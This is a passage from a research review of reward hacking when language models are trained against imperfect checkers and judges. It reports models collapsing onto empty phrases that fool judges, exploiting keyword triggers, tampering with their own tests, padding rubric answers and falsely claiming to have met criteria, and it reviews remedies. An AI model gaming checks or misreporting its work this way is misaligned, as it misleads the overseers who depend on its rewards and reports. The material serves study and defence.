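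Clipping the reward, or passing it through a sigmoid or logarithm, would have made little difference in these studies. These transformations can only change the gap between the two values of a pass-or-fail reward, which has the same effect as changing β, and GRPO cancels even that when it divides by the group's standard deviation. None of the studies compares a bounded reward with an unbounded version of the same reward, so they show which failures can still happen despite a bound, but not how many a bound prevents.

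### Collapse onto answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer, and the response earned 1 if the judge marked them as matching and 0 otherwise. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model was writing generic opening phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of checker errors, report that a single such phrase came to make up 94% of the outputs.

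Zhao and colleagues then gave different judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. On one set of general questions, the judge from the collapsed run accepted them 51% of the time on average. Llama3-70B accepted 66%, GPT-4o 10%, and GPT-o1 and Claude 4 about 1%. Larger judges were not always harder to fool, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%.

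The tilted policy would have kept empty phrases as rare among accepted outputs as they were in the base policy. Real training can instead favour whatever earns the reward on every prompt, as it sometimes did in the multiplication experiment.

In catastrophic Goodhart the KL divergence can stay close to zero, but in this collapse it rose sharply. If the base policy gives one fixed reply once in a million times, a policy that gives it 94% of the time has a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the base policy. At β = 0.1 the KL penalty would be 1.3, more than the whole range of the reward. At the β of 0.005 used in the Preference as Reward experiments, it would be only 0.06. Combining a bounded reward with a KL penalty can therefore prevent this kind of failure, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

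Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated one training setup with different random seeds to see how often runs collapse. They used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, and three of ten on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Of all the wrong outputs the judge accepted, 88% were empty.

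The number of wrong outputs the judge accepted varied widely between MATH runs, with a mean of 655 and a median of 168. A stronger policy with 7 billion parameters was also rewarded for wrong outputs, with 96, 164 and 191 false positives in three runs, but about 85% of its rewarded outputs were correct, compared with 52.5% for the small model.

Li and colleagues also trained against General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers. Before training, they tested it with strings that fooled other judges on most questions. These strings fooled General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of questions in every benchmark they tried, and on none in MATH. But when they used it as a training reward, all five runs collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, General-Verifier made one up and then approved the solution, an exploit that the earlier test with known exploits had not revealed.

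### Errors that training can and cannot exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted different errors, usually one at a time, in an otherwise perfect checker. They used a variant of GRPO to train two open models for 500 steps to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often each trained model solved a new problem in one attempt.

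| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
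| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A policy can't learn to cause random errors, because they don't depend on the output. Systematic errors depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword, which a policy may learn to produce or avoid.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and accepts wrong answers at random half the time. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, and tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(0.5/β). The random errors therefore have only the effect of doubling β, and accuracy still approaches 100% as β shrinks. If the checker instead accepts the same wrong answers every time, accuracy stops at a limit that depends on the ratio of the two rates.

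Random errors can do harm in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another study, with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The formula above gives one reason, which is that flips shrink the lead while the penalty stays the same.

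The two keywords are equally easy to write, and the checker accepted them equally often, so the difference in outcomes must come from the text the models wrote with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of mostly correct arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up result.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from how often the trigger appears before training and from its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average GRPO advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger, computed with the perfect checker. In a group of four with two correct answers, for example, a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If the trigger appears in ten outputs from such groups and three of them are correct, its conditional advantage is (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4.

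They tested this by training a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, using a checker that accepted any output containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
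| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers. Once nearly every output contains the phrase, nearly every output passes and accuracy stops rising. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage causes collapse if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, training on the correct answers removes it before it can spread. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

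The conditional advantage is better for explaining outcomes than for predicting them, because a developer would need to know both the trigger and the true answers to calculate it. The checker's initial error rate is easier to measure but can mislead. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker's tolerance so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the final results were worse, particularly for OLMo.

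A trigger also has no effect if the policy never produces it during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the same flaw did not affect it. Gupta and Joshi report a similar dependence on the starting model where the policy could tamper with its own tests. Two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. When models were first trained on examples, only 1.2% of which contained tampering, two of six learned to tamper, and their true performance collapsed.

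The "python" flaw became much less harmful when the checker applied it only some of the time. When the rule applied to 80% of the outputs containing the word, learning was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and the Qwen model began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the rule wasn't exploited, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This may be because applying the rule inconsistently removes wrong answers from the top-score set. A wrong answer containing "python" earns 1, the same as a correct answer, if the rule always applies, but only 0.5 on average if it applies half the time.

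Gupta and Joshi find the same division across their 58 studies. Exploitable false positives lead to plateaus or collapse, random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. Judges tend to make the more dangerous mistake of accepting wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

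### Higher scores, worse answers

Tasks such as medical advice have no answer key, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, between 0 and 1. The policy can therefore increase its reward in many small ways without any single extreme score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. Either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the answers during training. A panel of three frontier models regraded them on the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel models.

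With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

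But a stronger judge did not make the answers better overall. On the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

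Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. The trained model met more of the first kind (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

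These results come from one training run per configuration. All the graders were language models, although the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. If the finding holds, a tighter bound would not have helped, because padded answers earn ordinary scores, and a clip low enough to remove their advantage would also remove the credit for a complete answer.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found that a model can earn credit by claiming to have met the rubric. In one case, the judge gave full marks to a response that said a derivation was complete but didn't contain it. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of one model's science answers for this kind of language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to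 0.404.

A second model, trained with the same judge and reward, rarely did this. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889. Before reinforcement learning, the first model had learned to copy complete answers that a larger model wrote with access to the rubric, while the second had learned to match the larger model's word probabilities on answers it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the copied answers contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. That would fit the results on trigger phrases, where the outcome depended on how common the phrase was at the start.

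### Rewards that saturate

A bounded reward can also stop being useful because every output gets the maximum reward. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could compute the true score exactly. They used access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A program can list which features matter in each of the 124,416 possible situations. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions, and its true score was high if it cited the features that mattered and no others.

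They trained the model for 150 steps on this exact score or on one of several flawed versions. It started at 0.731 on rules it had not seen in training.

| What the training reward checked | Final training reward on unseen rules | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score (average of two runs) | Same as true score | 0.871 |
| Only whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
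| Whether the model cited every feature that mattered | 0.974 | 0.692 |

With the decision-only check, every output soon earned the maximum reward of 1, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true score drifted slightly down. Saturation isn't always harmless. In a second implementation with a different random seed, the model trained with the same check ended 0.094 below the one trained on the exact score.

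The last two rewards in the table did not penalise irrelevant citations, so the policy learned to cite seven or eight features where about three mattered. In the second implementation, the sufficiency check did harm in all ten tests, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was smaller than in the original runs, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference and ruled out three.

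They could predict the kind of failure without training a model. Their measure, selection error, is how often the reward scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. It is close to the pairwise error in the theory of best-of-n. Selection error was 0.504 for the decision-only check, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency check. A checker that used an outdated copy of the rules had a selection error of about 0.04 and did no damage, although it gave many explanations the wrong score. The order of the scores mattered more than their size, so rescaling them would not have repaired the flawed checks.

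Saturation also explains the plateau that Egashira and colleagues found when the checker accepted nearly correct answers. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer. If 99% of outputs pass, 96% of groups of four contain no difference in reward to learn from. The bound limited the damage in this case, because moving further from the truth earned no more reward, but it also stopped the model well short of what it could have learned.

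### A flawed checker that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, obtained a more reassuring result with test flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Among the base model's programs that passed the original tests, about 15% failed the larger set. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the margin for a meaningful difference before collecting the results.

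After 400 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty, the model with the weaker tests had a training reward 8.37 points higher. On new tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower when graded with the larger test set. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half of the preregistered margin of 1.5. The main measurements also held in two other model families.

The weaker tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. Zhang checked all of them and judged about 48% to be truly wrong, while the rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests. The share of truly wrong programs did not grow during training. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and on the task pattern that produced the most of them, all 55 confirmed errors were different programs. This is close to what theory predicts, which is that the mix of programs in the top-score set stays unchanged.

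The contrast with the collapsed runs fits the trigger-based account, since an empty reply could earn the reward on almost any mathematics problem, whereas an incorrect program that passes three tests on one task usually does not help on the next. The lack of harm may also reflect the small amount of training. Both versions improved on new tasks by only about 2 points, so a gap of 0.75 points would still be more than a third of the total gain. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps. There was a hint of damage on the 47 new tasks with weak original tests, where the model trained on the larger set finished 1.6 points ahead. However, five tasks accounted for most of that lead, and the other model families did not clearly confirm it.

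### Repairing the checker

Since the bound leaves these flaws in place, most remedies change the checker. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, all marked as wrong, to 160,000 graded examples for training a judge. Judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the empty responses, including ones not in the training data, and their agreement with GPT-4o on ordinary answers remained high. According to Gupta and Joshi, though, nobody had tested this repair as a reward during training.

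Li and colleagues did run that test with their own hardened judge. They searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers, then trained Qwen3-30B to reject them. With the new judge, none of the ten MATH runs or ten GSM8K runs collapsed. The average number of accepted errors on MATH fell from 655 to 42, and true accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%. Over all 20 runs, accepted empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74, so the repair also covered an exploit that the search had not found. The repair was incomplete, since two of the MATH runs still ended with very short answers. Newly found strings also still fooled a different judge, which they had hardened with a broader mix of strings, about 12% of the time.

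Occasional use of a perfect checker can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was mostly only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept writing the trigger but learned to write it alongside correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose removing a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each training step. The judge grades all outputs in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns credit every time. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and had both the training judge and a stronger judge grade the answers every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical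 score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell.

Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Like Preference as Reward, dropout did more to slow the decline than to raise the peak. The science score still fell 16 points from its best, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because a trick that exploited a dropped criterion could no longer earn reward from a near-copy of it. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none.

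Another option is to stop training before the decline, but the training reward can't show when to stop because it usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.
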